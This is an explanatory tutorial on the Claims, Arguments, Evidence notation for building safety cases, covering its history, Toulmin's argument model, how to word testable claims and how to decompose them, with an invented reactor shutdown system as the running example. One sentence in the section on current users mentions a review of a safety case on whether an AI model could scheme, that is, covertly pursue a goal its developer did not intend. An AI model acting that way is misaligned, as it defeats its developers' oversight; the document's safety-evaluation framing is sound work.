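# Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE): how to build and check a structured safety argument

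## What a CAE case is and where it comes from

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a notation for setting out why people believe a system is safe. Its users state a claim about the system and break it into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test report or an analysis, can support or refute each one. They use CAE mainly to write safety cases, which are documented arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is adequately safe for a given use in a given environment. When the argument is about another property, such as security or reliability, engineers call it an assurance case.

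The definition includes the word "adequately" because no system is free of risk. British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and allows them to weigh the cost. The definition also includes the use and the environment because safety depends on both. A valve that is safe on a water pipe may be dangerous on a gas line. A safety case must also include an explanation of why the evidence is enough, so a folder of good test results is not a safety case on its own.

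### Why regulators asked for an argument

Early safety laws prescribed specific remedies for specific dangers. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of Hartley Colliery, where 204 miners suffocated in 1862 after part of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft. Britain then required every seam in a mine to have at least two ways out. A rule like this protects against the kind of accident that prompted it but does little to protect against new kinds.

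In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens proposed instead that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Support for this approach grew after an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into Piper Alpha, recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in Britain had fallen by more than 75% within a decade of the change. Much else probably changed offshore after Piper Alpha, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to safety cases.

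*Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) lists several problems with purely prescriptive rules. A company that has carried out every required action has done its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the blame falls on the rules and whoever wrote them. The rules are also based on past experience, so they may suit new technology poorly and are sometimes dangerous themselves. And because they fix the best practice of their time, they can keep companies from adopting better practice later.

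Software standards generally list the evidence a developer must produce but leave out the reasoning that makes it sufficient. DO-178B, the 1993 guidelines for aircraft software, allowed developers to use alternative methods if they gave a rationale showing that the software would still meet its safety objectives. Rushby notes that this was difficult because DO-178B gave no explicit rationale for its own methods. Its 2011 successor, DO-178C, names an assurance case as one way to present the rationale for an alternative method.

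Still, the standards have some evidence in their favor. In 2015, Rushby knew of no serious aircraft incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements for the software. So an explicit argument seems most necessary where a system or method is new and has little historical record.

A safety case does not have to do without standards, either. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, describe three approaches, which they draw as the corners of a triangle. Take a plant's automatic shutdown system:

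- An engineer can make claims about its behaviour, for instance that it stops the plant whenever the temperature passes a limit, and support them with progressively more detailed arguments and evidence.
- The engineer can show that the developers complied with an accepted standard.
- Or the engineer can start from known vulnerabilities, such as a sensor that sticks at one reading, and show that none of them causes a problem in this system.

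The approaches can be combined, and Bishop and colleagues expect a mixture when a system contains off-the-shelf components. They think compliance alone works well in stable fields with long experience. CAE belongs mainly to the first approach, but a CAE case can use a certificate of compliance or a vulnerability analysis as evidence.

### The three kinds of node

A CAE diagram has three kinds of node. The consultancy Adelard, which developed the notation, defines them in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*.

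A claim is a statement that someone can judge true or false. One of Adelard's examples is "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation". Others concern the system's development, such as "Unit testing is complete" and "Design personnel are suitably qualified". A claim node can also hold context, such as the meaning of the claim's terms.

An argument describes how a claim connects to its support. Adelard's examples are "argue by considering safety of subsystems" and "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards".

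Evidence is a reference to a record, such as "the hardware reliability analysis report". The node usually summarises the record and links to it, so the diagram stays small even if the reports are thousands of pages long.

The top-level claim, which the whole case supports, is at the top, and arrows run upwards from support to whatever it supports. A newcomer can read downwards, asking why anyone should believe each claim. A reviewer may prefer to read upwards, asking whether each claim follows from what is beneath it. Suppose that a claim rests on one test report and one sub-claim, and that the sub-claim rests on two further reports. This case has two argument steps, one for each move from support to claim. Rushby reads the supports within a step as joined by "and", so if the sub-claim is false, the step no longer establishes the claim above it, however good the test report is. To protect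 against this, an author can give the upper claim a second, independent argument, as Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) recommend in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*.

The argument node is optional in Adelard's basic notation. An author may link evidence or a sub-claim directly to the claim above if the approach is simple or the intended audience knows it well, though Adelard says including the node is good practice in many cases. The author judges what is obvious, and readers who don't find it obvious have to work out the argument themselves. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whom Rushby quotes, reported in 1995 that in the industrial safety cases they studied, they invariably had to add notes and cross-references to pull out the argument, even though it was often convincing.

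### Toulmin's six elements

The idea that a conclusion needs more than facts to support it goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin thought that formal logic, with its premises and conclusions, was a poor model of how people argue in practice, and he replaced those two parts with six elements. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, retells Toulmin's best-known example, about a man named Harry.

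| Element | Its part in the argument | Harry's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assertion that someone must justify if challenged | Harry is a British subject |
| Grounds (Toulmin's "data") | The facts on which the claim rests | Harry was born in Bermuda |
| Warrant | The general rule that licenses the move from grounds to claim | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject |
| Backing | The reason to trust the warrant | Statutes and other legal provisions |
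| Qualifier | The strength of the conclusion | "Presumably" |
| Rebuttal | Exceptions in which the warrant does not apply | His parents were aliens, or he has become a naturalised American |

The speaker supplies the elements one at a time as a doubter questions him. He gives the grounds when asked what the claim is based on, and the warrant when asked why being born in Bermuda would make someone a British subject. If the doubter questions the warrant, the speaker cites the statutes. The warrant holds only "generally", so the claim needs a "presumably".

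Toulmin distinguishes the grounds for a claim from the absence of a rebuttal. In his example, Harry's birth in Bermuda is grounds for presuming that he is British, while the fact that his parents were not aliens only removes one reason to doubt it. In safety engineering, a test that shows a system working differs in the same way from an inspection that rules out one particular fault.

Backing differs from field to field, even where the warrants look alike. "A whale will be a mammal" rests on a system of classification, and "a Bermudan will be a Briton" rests on law. Verheij also gives Toulmin's third example, "a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim", which rests on statistics. Someone checking such a warrant has to know which kind of backing to ask for.

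Bishop and colleagues match CAE's claims to Toulmin's claims, its evidence to his grounds, and its arguments to his warrant and backing combined. Their summary of Toulmin leaves out the qualifier and the rebuttal, and the basic CAE notation has no node for either.

### From Sizewell B to Assurance 2.0

Safety cases are older than CAE. The British nuclear industry has written them since the 1950s, at first as narratives about a plant's design. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American type of reactor in which computers carried out more functions, including emergency shutdown. According to Rushby, engineers working on the safety case realised that they had no good way to fit computer systems into it. They solved this by requiring an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals.

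Robin Bloomfield worked on this problem at the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state electricity company, assessing software for the protection systems of what became the Sizewell B power station. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), he and Peter Froome later founded Adelard to apply the ideas. It is not quite clear how much they owed to Toulmin. Bishop and colleagues say that Adelard's approach was based on Toulmin's work and on experience from real safety cases, while Bloomfield and Bishop write that it resembles Toulmin's but developed "somewhat independently".

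Research projects paid for by the European Union and the British nuclear industry turned the idea into a method in the 1990s. In 1997 the British defence standard 00-55 became the first standard to explicitly require a software safety case, and in 1998 Adelard published its safety case development manual, ASCAD. The structure was not quite settled, and in a 1998 paper Bishop and Bloomfield still listed a fourth element, "inference", for the rules that carry an argument from evidence to claim. They also had a commercial reason for writing the case alongside the design. Assessing the software of the computer-based protection system at the Canadian nuclear plant Darlington took about 50 person-years, probably more than writing it had taken, and the delay to the reactor's start cost many millions of dollars in lost income.

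Knowing a notation is not enough to argue well. In 2010, Bloomfield and Bishop wrote that people broke claims down very informally, seldom made the argument explicit, and had little guidance on which sub-claims to choose. To address this, Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova introduced the CAE blocks in 2014. These are five standard forms of argument step: concretion, decomposition, substitution, calculation and evidence incorporation.

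The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, is neutral between notations. The second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), replaced the 2011 edition, and the British standards body BSI lists it as current. It specifies the structure and terminology of an assurance case and compares its terms with those of CAE and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the other widely used notation. It sets no requirements for the quality of a case's contents, so a weak argument can conform to it.

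Rushby, who helped develop the newest version of the method, had earlier called Toulmin's continuing influence on safety cases "unfortunate", because logic lets people check reasoning separately from its subject matter and Toulmin's scheme does not. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) then published *Assurance 2.0*, a manifesto for a stricter kind of case. In their later paper, they explain that every step needs a written justification, and that a claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. Authors also record defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt some part of the case, so the method again includes something like Toulmin's rebuttal.

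### Who uses CAE now

GSN is a more common notation than CAE, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). The best figure for CAE's use comes from *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*, which City, University of London submitted to Britain's 2021 research assessment. It reports that more than 300 organisations used ASCE, Adelard's software for building cases, and that at least half of them worked in CAE. The count is not independent, because it comes from Adelard and City helped to develop CAE.

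CAE is still centred on nuclear power. The CAE blocks are a core part of the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 guideline on assessing software. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) also lists August 2024 guidance from CINIF, a British nuclear industry forum.

Use of CAE in defence is more mixed. Bloomfield and Bishop reported in 2010 that GSN dominated the British sector. Adelard quotes a Ministry of Defence compliance manager praising ASCE, but ASCE also draws GSN diagrams, so the quote does not show which notation the ministry prefers. City, University of London reports that Assurance 2.0 is the basis of a project in the United States, part of a programme on automated software certification run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

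For security, Stroud points to work by two British government bodies: the National Cyber Security Centre's September 2021 material on principles-based assurance and the National Protective Security Authority's November 2022 guidance on safety under cyberattack.

AI is the most recent field. In April 2026 the British nuclear regulator, ONR, published research by Adelard on the safety of AI technologies. ONR has also proposed developing outlines of mock safety cases for particular uses of AI, focusing on claims and arguments. Stroud's talk also covered an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case about whether a model was able to scheme, that is, to covertly pursue a goal its developer did not intend.

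### A first sketch of the shutdown system

The example for the coming sections is invented, though it is close to the problem that the Sizewell engineers faced. A plant has an automatic system that watches the temperature and shuts the plant down when it climbs too high. Each occasion on which the system has to act is a demand, and the chance that it fails to act is its probability of failure on demand. The owner believes that this is at most 1 in 1,000. With one node of each kind, the case looks like this:

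```
CLAIM      The shutdown system fails on at most
           1 demand in 1,000.
              ^
              |
ARGUMENT   Argue from the results of simulated demands.
              ^
              |
EVIDENCE   Test report: 3,000 simulated demands,
           no failures.
```

It is easy to follow, but a regulator should not accept it. The owner has not specified which version of the system the claim covers or what counts as a failure, such as whether shutting the plant down thirty seconds late would be one. The claim also covers the sensors, software and valves together, but a test that feeds simulated temperatures to the software may never involve a real sensor or valve.

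The argument node states a kind of reasoning but not why results from simulated demands should apply to real ones. If the testers simulated only slow rises in temperature, 3,000 successes are weak grounds for confidence about a sudden one. The owner has also made unwritten assumptions, for instance that the plant runs the same software the testers ran and that nobody changes the trip limit afterwards.

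The report's finding of "no failures" is only as reliable as the test rig's ability to recognise a failure. Someone also still has to work out how much confidence 3,000 results without a failure can give in a figure of 1 in 1,000. In Toulmin's terms, the owner has given a claim and some grounds and hinted at a warrant, but has given no backing, qualifier or rebuttal. So far, only the owner has looked for a reason to reject the case.

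## Stating the top-level claim so that it can be tested

The owner's first sketch started with a number, 1 demand in 1,000. But most safety cases start with a claim like "the shutdown system is adequately safe", which is what the regulator has to decide. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model arguments about autonomous systems for Britain's defence science laboratory, say that such claims are in practice too vague, or too far removed, for evidence to support or refute them directly.

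Suppose an engineer and a neighbour of the plant both accept that the system will fail about once in 1,000 demands, but only the engineer thinks this is adequate. More tests will not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about how the system behaves and disagree only about what "adequately" means.

A claim that states a number can be tested. If the claim is that a system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and it fails on 10 of 1,000 realistic ones, the claim would be very hard to believe. A system that met the claim would fail 10 or more times in fewer than one in a million such trials.

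*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) asks for precise, "atomic" claims, so that a reader can judge each one true or false as a whole. "The system is fast and accurate" should therefore be two claims, since a system can be one without the other.

### What a usable claim has to fix

A claim that people can test has to fix five things. The figures for the shutdown system are invented.

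| What to fix | In the shutdown system |
|---|---|
| The object and its version | The installed sensors and valves, with software release 4.2 |
| The property | Stops the plant within 10 seconds of the temperature passing 500°C |
| The environment | Normal operating power, with temperature rises of up to 5°C a second |
| The period of use | The ten years until the next refit, with a full test every year |
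| The criterion of acceptability | Fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 |

The object matters because safety is not a property of a part on its own. Bishop and colleagues argue that nobody can call an off-the-shelf component safe in isolation, though its supplier can show that it "does what it says on the tin". For a sensor, the supplier would need to support claims about its accuracy, speed and ways of failing. The use determines which of these properties matter for safety. In a system that only gives advice, for example, slow output may be harmless, but inaccurate output may not be.

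Bishop and colleagues also recommend wording a claim in terms of what someone can observe at the level it describes. At the boundary between the plant and its shutdown system, someone can observe temperature readings and trip signals (which stop the plant), so a claim at that level might be that the system sends a trip signal whenever any two readings exceed the limit. Claims about the software's internal design belong lower in the argument.

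The environment and the period can change how hard a claim is to defend. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) outline a case that an advanced AI model lacks the ability to add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. They note that a real case should specify how the developer will release the model, for instance to a few users first or to everyone at once. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to copy, it cannot effectively take the model back or control when its use ends, so the case has to cover risks further into the future.

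### The concretion block

Specifying these five things changes the claim, and the author has to justify the change. The CAE block for this is concretion. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived it and the other four blocks from an analysis of real cases.

A concretion block replaces some aspect of a claim with a more precise definition. *Justifying the Dependability and Security of Business-Critical Blockchain-based Applications* (2021) explains that this can mean adding a definition or a quantity. Rushby gives the examples of replacing "safe" with a claim about the probability of various kinds of loss, and "secure" with "secure against specific threats". The original claim stays at the top of the case, with the more precise claim beneath it as support.

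```
CLAIM        The shutdown system is adequately safe.
                ^
                |
CONCRETION   Define the system, its conditions of use
             and what "adequately safe" means for it.
                ^
                |
                +--- SIDE-CLAIM: Any system that meets
                |    the claim below is adequately safe
                |    for this plant.
                |
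CLAIM        On at most 1 demand in 1,000, the installed
             sensors and valves, with software release
             4.2, fail to stop the plant within 10
             seconds of the temperature passing 500°C,
             at normal power, with rises of up to 5°C a
             second, until the refit in ten years, given
             a full test every year.
```

The side-claim states the condition under which the step holds. Here it must guarantee that if the precise claim is true, the vague one is also true. This implication is easy to reverse by mistake. For example, "passes its acceptance test" is a poor definition of "safe" because a system that passes may still be unsafe, even though a safe system will probably pass.

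To support the side-claim, the owner must first explain where 1 in 1,000 comes from. The danger is an overheating that nothing stops, and its expected frequency is the number of demands a year multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. With one demand a year, the limit allows one such overheating every 1,000 years on average. Suppose the plant's safety rules tolerate this. With five demands a year, the same limit would allow one every 200 years, so the owner would need a stricter limit even though the shutdown system had not changed. Part of the evidence for the side-claim therefore has to come from a study of the whole plant.

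The owner also has to show that the conditions in the precise claim match real use. If a blocked coolant pipe could make the temperature rise by 20°C a second, the precise claim might be true even though the plant was in danger. Each condition the owner adds usually makes the precise claim easier to prove but the side-claim harder to prove.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues use a similar step to replace "this object has the property" with "this object meets these requirements". Their side-claim is that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. If the specification for the shutdown system were incomplete because it left out sudden temperature rises, the system could meet every requirement and still be dangerous.

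### How a regulator's criterion enters

Regulators often have their own definition of acceptable risk, and the owner has to address it in the side-claim. For instance, British offshore operators must show that they have identified the major accident hazards and that risks to people are "as low as reasonably practicable", according to NCC Group (2026). Rushby considers concretion particularly relevant under such rules.

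But a numerical limit is not enough to meet this criterion. Suppose a second temperature sensor would cost very little and halve the number of failures. A system without it might still fail on only 1 demand in 1,000, but the risk would not be as low as reasonably practicable. The owner therefore needs to state in the side-claim both that the limit is tolerable and that any further reduction would cost far too much for the risk it removed. To support the second point, the owner needs to compare possible improvements and their costs, because even very good test results for the existing design cannot show it.

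### Numerical and qualitative criteria

The top-level claim made by Goemans and colleagues is that there is no unacceptable cyber risk. They did not put a number in it because they thought that nobody could reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for the most advanced AI, and that tying test results to such a threshold would suggest more rigour than was achievable. They concede that a qualitative threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

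They also leave someone outside the case to decide how much risk is acceptable. Whoever decides has to weigh the model's benefits too, so the argument leaves those out. This seems reasonable, since a developer should probably not be the only judge of how much risk other people bear. But it means a reader can accept all the test results and still reject the conclusion, like the plant's neighbour. Goemans and colleagues reduce this problem by making the lower-level claims measurable, for instance by comparing the model's score on a set of tasks with a junior security specialist's.

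The reason to put a number in the claim is that the author must then show how the evidence leads to it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow claims to contain probabilities, such as a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's advice that an author who ultimately wants to argue for a probability should put it inside the claim and arrange the case to justify it.

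The choice to include a number in the claim also depends on whether failures can be counted. A number is the better choice for a shutdown system, because engineers can simulate thousands of demands on it and agree on which ones it failed. Goemans and colleagues had good reason to avoid a number for the cyberattack risk from an AI model. Nobody can rerun a year of the world's cyberattacks with and without a particular model, so a figure would rest largely on expert judgement.

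An author can also get a number from a standard, which Barrett and colleagues call an indirect probability. The author shows that the developers followed the standard, then uses the failure rate it gives for doing so. The industrial standard IEC 61508, for example, gives a range of failure probabilities for each of its safety integrity levels, which are grades of rigour in development. Engineers still debate how much reliability each level justifies. Barrett and colleagues point out that no comparable standard exists for the most advanced AI.

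### Strong claims and well-supported claims

A probability stated in a claim is separate from the probability that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and past records show that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. That 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are. If the forecast were "a 70% chance of sun", its reliability would still be a separate figure from the 70%.

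How strongly someone should believe that the deployed system will be safe (P_dss) depends on the probability of safety stated in the claim (P_c) and the confidence that the argument deserves (P_conf), so P_dss = f(P_c, P_conf). A developer can make a very strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, and accept lower confidence in it, or make a weaker claim, such as that serious harm has at most a certain probability, and hold it with more confidence.

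Barrett and colleagues do not specify the function f. One cautious choice is to assume that the system fails every time if the claim is false. Then, if the owner has confidence c that the system fails on at most a fraction p of demands, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most c × p + (1 − c).

- With 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 0.051, or 1 in 20.
- With 99.5% confidence in 1 in 100, it comes to about 0.015, or 1 in 67.

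The weaker claim therefore gives the better guarantee, because most of the 0.051 comes from the 5% doubt about the stronger claim. The calculation pessimistically assumes that a system that misses the target of 1 in 1,000 fails on every demand, when it is more likely to fail on 1 in 500. But it still shows that claiming a lower failure rate can weaken a case if there is more doubt about the claim.

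However, the owner can't just choose the claim that is easiest to defend. If the plant needs 1 in 1,000, a well-supported claim of 1 in 100 is not enough. The owner would have to find better evidence or add another layer of protection.

### Claims about the system and claims about the case

Some claims in safety cases are about the evidence ("the test records are complete") or the case itself ("the argument considers the right version of the software") rather than the system. Bishop and colleagues call these meta-claims. They propose putting meta-claims in a separate tree, with the quality of the safety case at the top, while the main tree argues that the system behaves safely. They give a British Civil Aviation Authority software standard as an example of mixing the two kinds of claim.

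We separate the two kinds of claim because they call for different repairs. If someone loses a test report, the valves are as reliable as before, but the owner has less reason to trust them and needs to find the report or repeat the test. If a valve sticks, the owner needs a new valve. When both kinds of claim directly support the same conclusion, a reader who finds one false cannot easily tell whether the plant is in danger or just poorly documented.

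Claims about development methods can cause similar confusion. Rushby examines a published example in which two claims support the conclusion that a control system is "acceptably safe to operate". The first is that the developers have dealt with all identified hazards, and the second is that they built the software to the appropriate safety integrity level. He objects that nothing connects the claim about hazards to the claim about method. His revision keeps only hazards at the top of the argument and moves the integrity level down to the analysis of how often each hazard will occur, where it supports the assumed rate of software failure.

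### Three badly worded claims

The claim "The temperature sensor is safe" cannot be tested as written, because a sensor on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, and the claim gives no version, property or period. A better claim is "For twelve months after calibration, a model T sensor with firmware 3.1 reads within 2°C of the true temperature between 0 and 600°C." A separate claim should cover whether 2°C is accurate enough for this plant.

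The claim "The shutdown software has been thoroughly tested" is about the evidence, and it gives no criterion for "thoroughly". The owner should first state what the tests are meant to show: "Release 4.2 sends a trip signal within 1 second whenever any two temperature readings exceed 500°C." The claim about testing can then go in the separate tree as "The tests covered every requirement in issue 5 of the specification."

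Barrett and colleagues give "Deployed system does not pose any cyber-risk" as an example of a very strong claim. A single harmful use would refute it, and almost no evidence would be enough to establish it. Their weaker alternative limits the probability of harm above a certain number of dollars or lives, but it doesn't specify a time period or how the system is released. A fuller version would be: "While the developer offers version M only through its own servers, the probability that its misuse in cyberattacks causes more than $X billion of damage in any one year is at most Z%." Someone outside the case still has to choose X and Z.

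## Dividing a claim into sub-claims

The plant's owner now has a precise claim, but it covers sensors, software and valves together for ten years, and no single test could show that all of it is true. The owner therefore has to divide it into smaller claims. The work goes in a loop:

1. Pick a claim that has no support yet.
2. Choose one of the five CAE blocks.
3. Write the sub-claims that go with the block.
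4. Ask whether evidence could directly support or refute each sub-claim. If so, stop dividing it. If not, start again with that sub-claim.

The stopping rule comes from Bloomfield and colleagues. A practical way to apply it is to name the record that would prove the sub-claim wrong. For "sensor 2 reads within 2°C of the true temperature", that would be a calibration record. It is hard to name one for "the sensors are dependable", so the owner needs to divide that claim further. Once a claim passes this test, dividing it further adds to what reviewers must read without giving them anything more to check.

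Bloomfield and Rushby allow a branch of a finished argument to end in an assumption, or in a risk that the author identifies and accepts, instead of in evidence.

### The five blocks

- Concretion gives some aspect of a claim a more precise definition, as the owner did with "adequately safe".
- Decomposition divides some aspect of a claim into parts and makes a sub-claim about each.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object.
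- Calculation or proof derives a claim from other claims by mathematics or logic.
- Evidence incorporation attaches evidence that directly supports a claim.

The real cases from which Bloomfield and Netkachova derived the blocks came from various fields, according to *ASCE*, a datasheet for Adelard's software. This makes the blocks practical but doesn't guarantee that the guidance on them is complete. Rushby was surprised that Adelard's list of kinds of decomposition left out division by hazard, one of the most common ways to organise a safety argument. He thought Adelard might count it as division by environment.

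A small set of blocks helps an author who is stuck, because one of the five will probably suggest a next step. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* (Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield, 2015) added a visual guide called "Helping hand" and a tool that generates part of the claim structure. Each block also covers only one step, so its author can state exactly when the step is sound. Rushby thinks this is much harder for ready-made templates of whole arguments. According to *Trusta* (2023), a paper on software for reasoning about assurance cases, authors often merge several blocks into one in practice.

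The blocks' connection rules limit how an author may join nodes. An argument node has one parent claim, with one or more sub-claims and usually a side-claim below it. An author therefore can't stack one argument on another without writing the claim in between. Evidence supports claims, and nothing in the diagram supports evidence, so an author who wants to argue that a test report is trustworthy has to write that as a claim. Adelard's basic notation lets authors link evidence straight to a claim, but Rushby notes that this is discouraged. The same sub-claim may support several steps, but no claim may support itself through a chain of others.

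### When the parts add up

Suppose that a system X has parts X1 to Xn, and an author wants to establish a claim C about X from a separate sub-claim about each part. The step is sound if

C1(X1) and C2(X2) and … and Cn(Xn) and W together imply C(X),

where W is the side-claim, which states the conditions under which the parts add up.

Rushby gives an example in which they do. A system has to respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. These add up to 9, so the system meets its limit if the mechanism connecting the parts takes at most 1 millisecond. W also has to include that each part runs only once. If the second part sometimes ran twice, the total could reach 13 milliseconds before counting the connections. Whoever writes the argument also has to choose shorter limits for the parts, because three parts that each responded within 10 milliseconds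 could take 30 in total.

His other example is an aircraft, which can't be shown to be safe just by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. An engine and a wing might each pass every test, but the wing could still break if the engine vibrates at the wing's natural frequency. Because safety is a property of the whole system, *TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), a set of reports on self-driving vehicles, first divides the system into components, then divides the claims about each component into claims about properties such as timing and reliability.

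Some properties carry over directly from the parts to the whole. If no component of a program produces a runtime exception (an error that interrupts a running program), the program won't either, provided the list of components includes the code that joins them.

An author can sometimes check formally that the sub-claims imply the original claim. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, divide the claim that event a always precedes event b into the claims that a precedes some third event c and that c precedes b. If both are true, the original claim must be true. In a shutdown system, a might be an alarm, c a trip signal and b the closing of a valve. Most safety claims are in ordinary language, so someone has to judge whether the sub-claims imply the original claim.

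Readers also have to know whether the parent claim needs all of its sub-claims or only one. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) says that in GSN, experts have to judge which is meant. CAE authors normally join sub-claims with "and". Bloomfield and Rushby also allow "or", which they find useful for refuting objections.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a method for estimating confidence in the work of AI agents, has a stricter rule that each sub-claim must be necessary and the sub-claims together must be sufficient. For example, the method might divide a claim about a software repair into "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced", because the repair has failed if either is false.

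In a safety case, the sub-claims together must be sufficient to establish the parent claim, but they don't have to be necessary. In the timing example, the system could still meet its overall limit if the first part took 4 milliseconds instead of 3, as long as the connections took no time. So if a part misses its limit, the argument fails, but the system may still be fast enough. The engineers should first recalculate the total time.

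### Nine ways to decompose a claim

Rushby describes Adelard's kinds of decomposition and adds division by hazard.

| Divide by | When it suits | What must hold for the parts to add up |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A property of every part is also a property of the whole, like freedom from runtime exceptions | The list includes every part, and joining the parts adds no new way to fail |
| Architecture | The design limits how parts affect each other, for instance with partitions that stop faults spreading | The design really provides the protection that the claims about the parts rely on |
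| Property | The claim names a broad quality, like security, which covers confidentiality, integrity and availability | The narrower properties cover everything the broad one means in this case |
| Environment | The surroundings change the danger, as for an aircraft on the ground, in the air or in between | The list includes every environment the system will meet, and the transitions |
| Function | The system does several distinct jobs | The jobs make up the whole function and do not interfere with each other |
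| Operating mode | The system behaves differently at different times, as an aircraft does in takeoff, climb and cruise | There are no other modes, and switching between modes is safe |
| Configuration | Users install or set up the same system in several ways | Nobody uses a configuration that is missing from the list |
| Hazard | Analysts can list the ways in which the system could cause harm | The list is complete, and the sub-claims cover combinations of hazards |
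| Life-cycle phase | The risk changes over time, as when a reactor moves from operation to disposal | The phases leave no gap, and each starts in a condition that its sub-claim covers |

Division by phase can also work like a proof by induction. If a property is true when a system starts, and nothing the system does can make it false, it is always true.

Several kinds of decomposition may suit the same claim, and an author can use different kinds at different levels. Rushby reproduces part of the safety case for a real shutdown system. The excerpt combines four different decompositions to argue that the test environment was realistic. One divides the environment into simulated surroundings, testing tools and the integration of the two. Giving the integration its own sub-claim is good practice, because engineers who check only the parts can easily miss a fault in how they fit together.

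### Substitution

Sometimes an author can't get evidence about the object in the claim but can get it about a similar object. With a substitution block, the author makes the claim about the similar object and argues that the two are equivalent in the ways that matter.

One common use is to support a claim about a new version of a system with a claim about an old one. Suppose the plant ran software release 4.1 for six years, and release 4.2 changes only the wording on the operators' screen. The owner could use the record of 4.1 to support a claim about 4.2, but would have to show that the change cannot affect the trip signal. American regulators accept a similar argument for some medical devices, whose makers show that a new device is substantially equivalent to another.

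Another use is to replace the real system with a model. For example, an engineer might analyse a simulation of the shutdown system and argue that the real system behaves the same way. The two only need to be equivalent for the property in the claim. A simulation may be accurate enough to show that the logic is correct but not to predict how quickly a valve rusts.

However, small differences can matter a lot. Björkman, Frits and colleagues (2009), in *Model-Based Analysis of a Stepwise Shutdown Logic*, compared two designs for a reactor control system. Both were meant to move the reactor towards a safer state for 3 seconds, wait 12 seconds, and repeat if the readings were still too high. They differed mainly in how they handled a button that let operators cut the wait short. Björkman and colleagues found that small changes like this could cause unexpected errors that were hard to detect without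 model-based analysis. An author who argues that two versions are equivalent because the change was small should therefore have to show what the change could affect.

### Calculation and proof

An author uses a calculation block when a claim follows from other claims by arithmetic. Rushby's example is the average time a computer takes to retrieve data. If 90% of retrievals come from a fast store and take 1 millisecond, and the rest come from memory and take 11 milliseconds, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 milliseconds. Each of the three inputs is a sub-claim that needs its own support.

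The same block can be used with formal proof. Björkman and colleagues used model checking, in which a program examines every possible behaviour of a model and produces a counterexample if any behaviour breaks a requirement. They sketched a CAE case with the top-level claim "Shutdown system design meets reactor safety requirements", which they divided into functional and non-functional requirements. Model checking supported several of the functional claims, such as the claim that the operators' button bypasses the delay.

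This is stronger than testing, because a test covers only the situations that someone thought to try. But the proof is about the model. In one of the models, each temperature signal was either 0 for "below the limit" or 1 for "over the limit", so the proof could not reveal a sensor that reads too low. To reach a conclusion about the reactor, an author would need to add a substitution block and argue that the model matches the real system. *Safety Justification Frameworks* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) includes a sub-claim of this kind in its example. The engineers analyse source code, so they also have to show that the program the computer runs is consistent with that code.

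### Two levels of division for the shutdown system

Bishop and colleagues also say that a limit on failures per demand usually depends on the reliability of hardware and software, failures with a common cause, the connections between components, how likely staff are to find and repair faults, and how quickly they do so. The plant owner can use these factors as a checklist.

The owner starts by dividing the system into components. The claim allows 10 seconds and 1 failure in 1,000 demands (10 in 10,000), and the owner has to divide both limits among the components. The plant has three temperature sensors, and the software acts when any two read above 500°C.

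| Part | What it has to do | Time allowed | Failures allowed per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | At least two read above 500°C once the temperature has passed it | 3 seconds | 4 |
| Software | Sends a trip signal once two readings exceed 500°C | 1 second | 1 |
| Wiring | Carries the readings to the computer and the trip signal to the valves | 1 second | 1 |
| Valves | Stop the plant once they receive the trip signal | 5 seconds | 4 |

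Adding the failures gives a cautious estimate. If two parts fail on the same demand, the sum counts that demand twice and overstates the true total.

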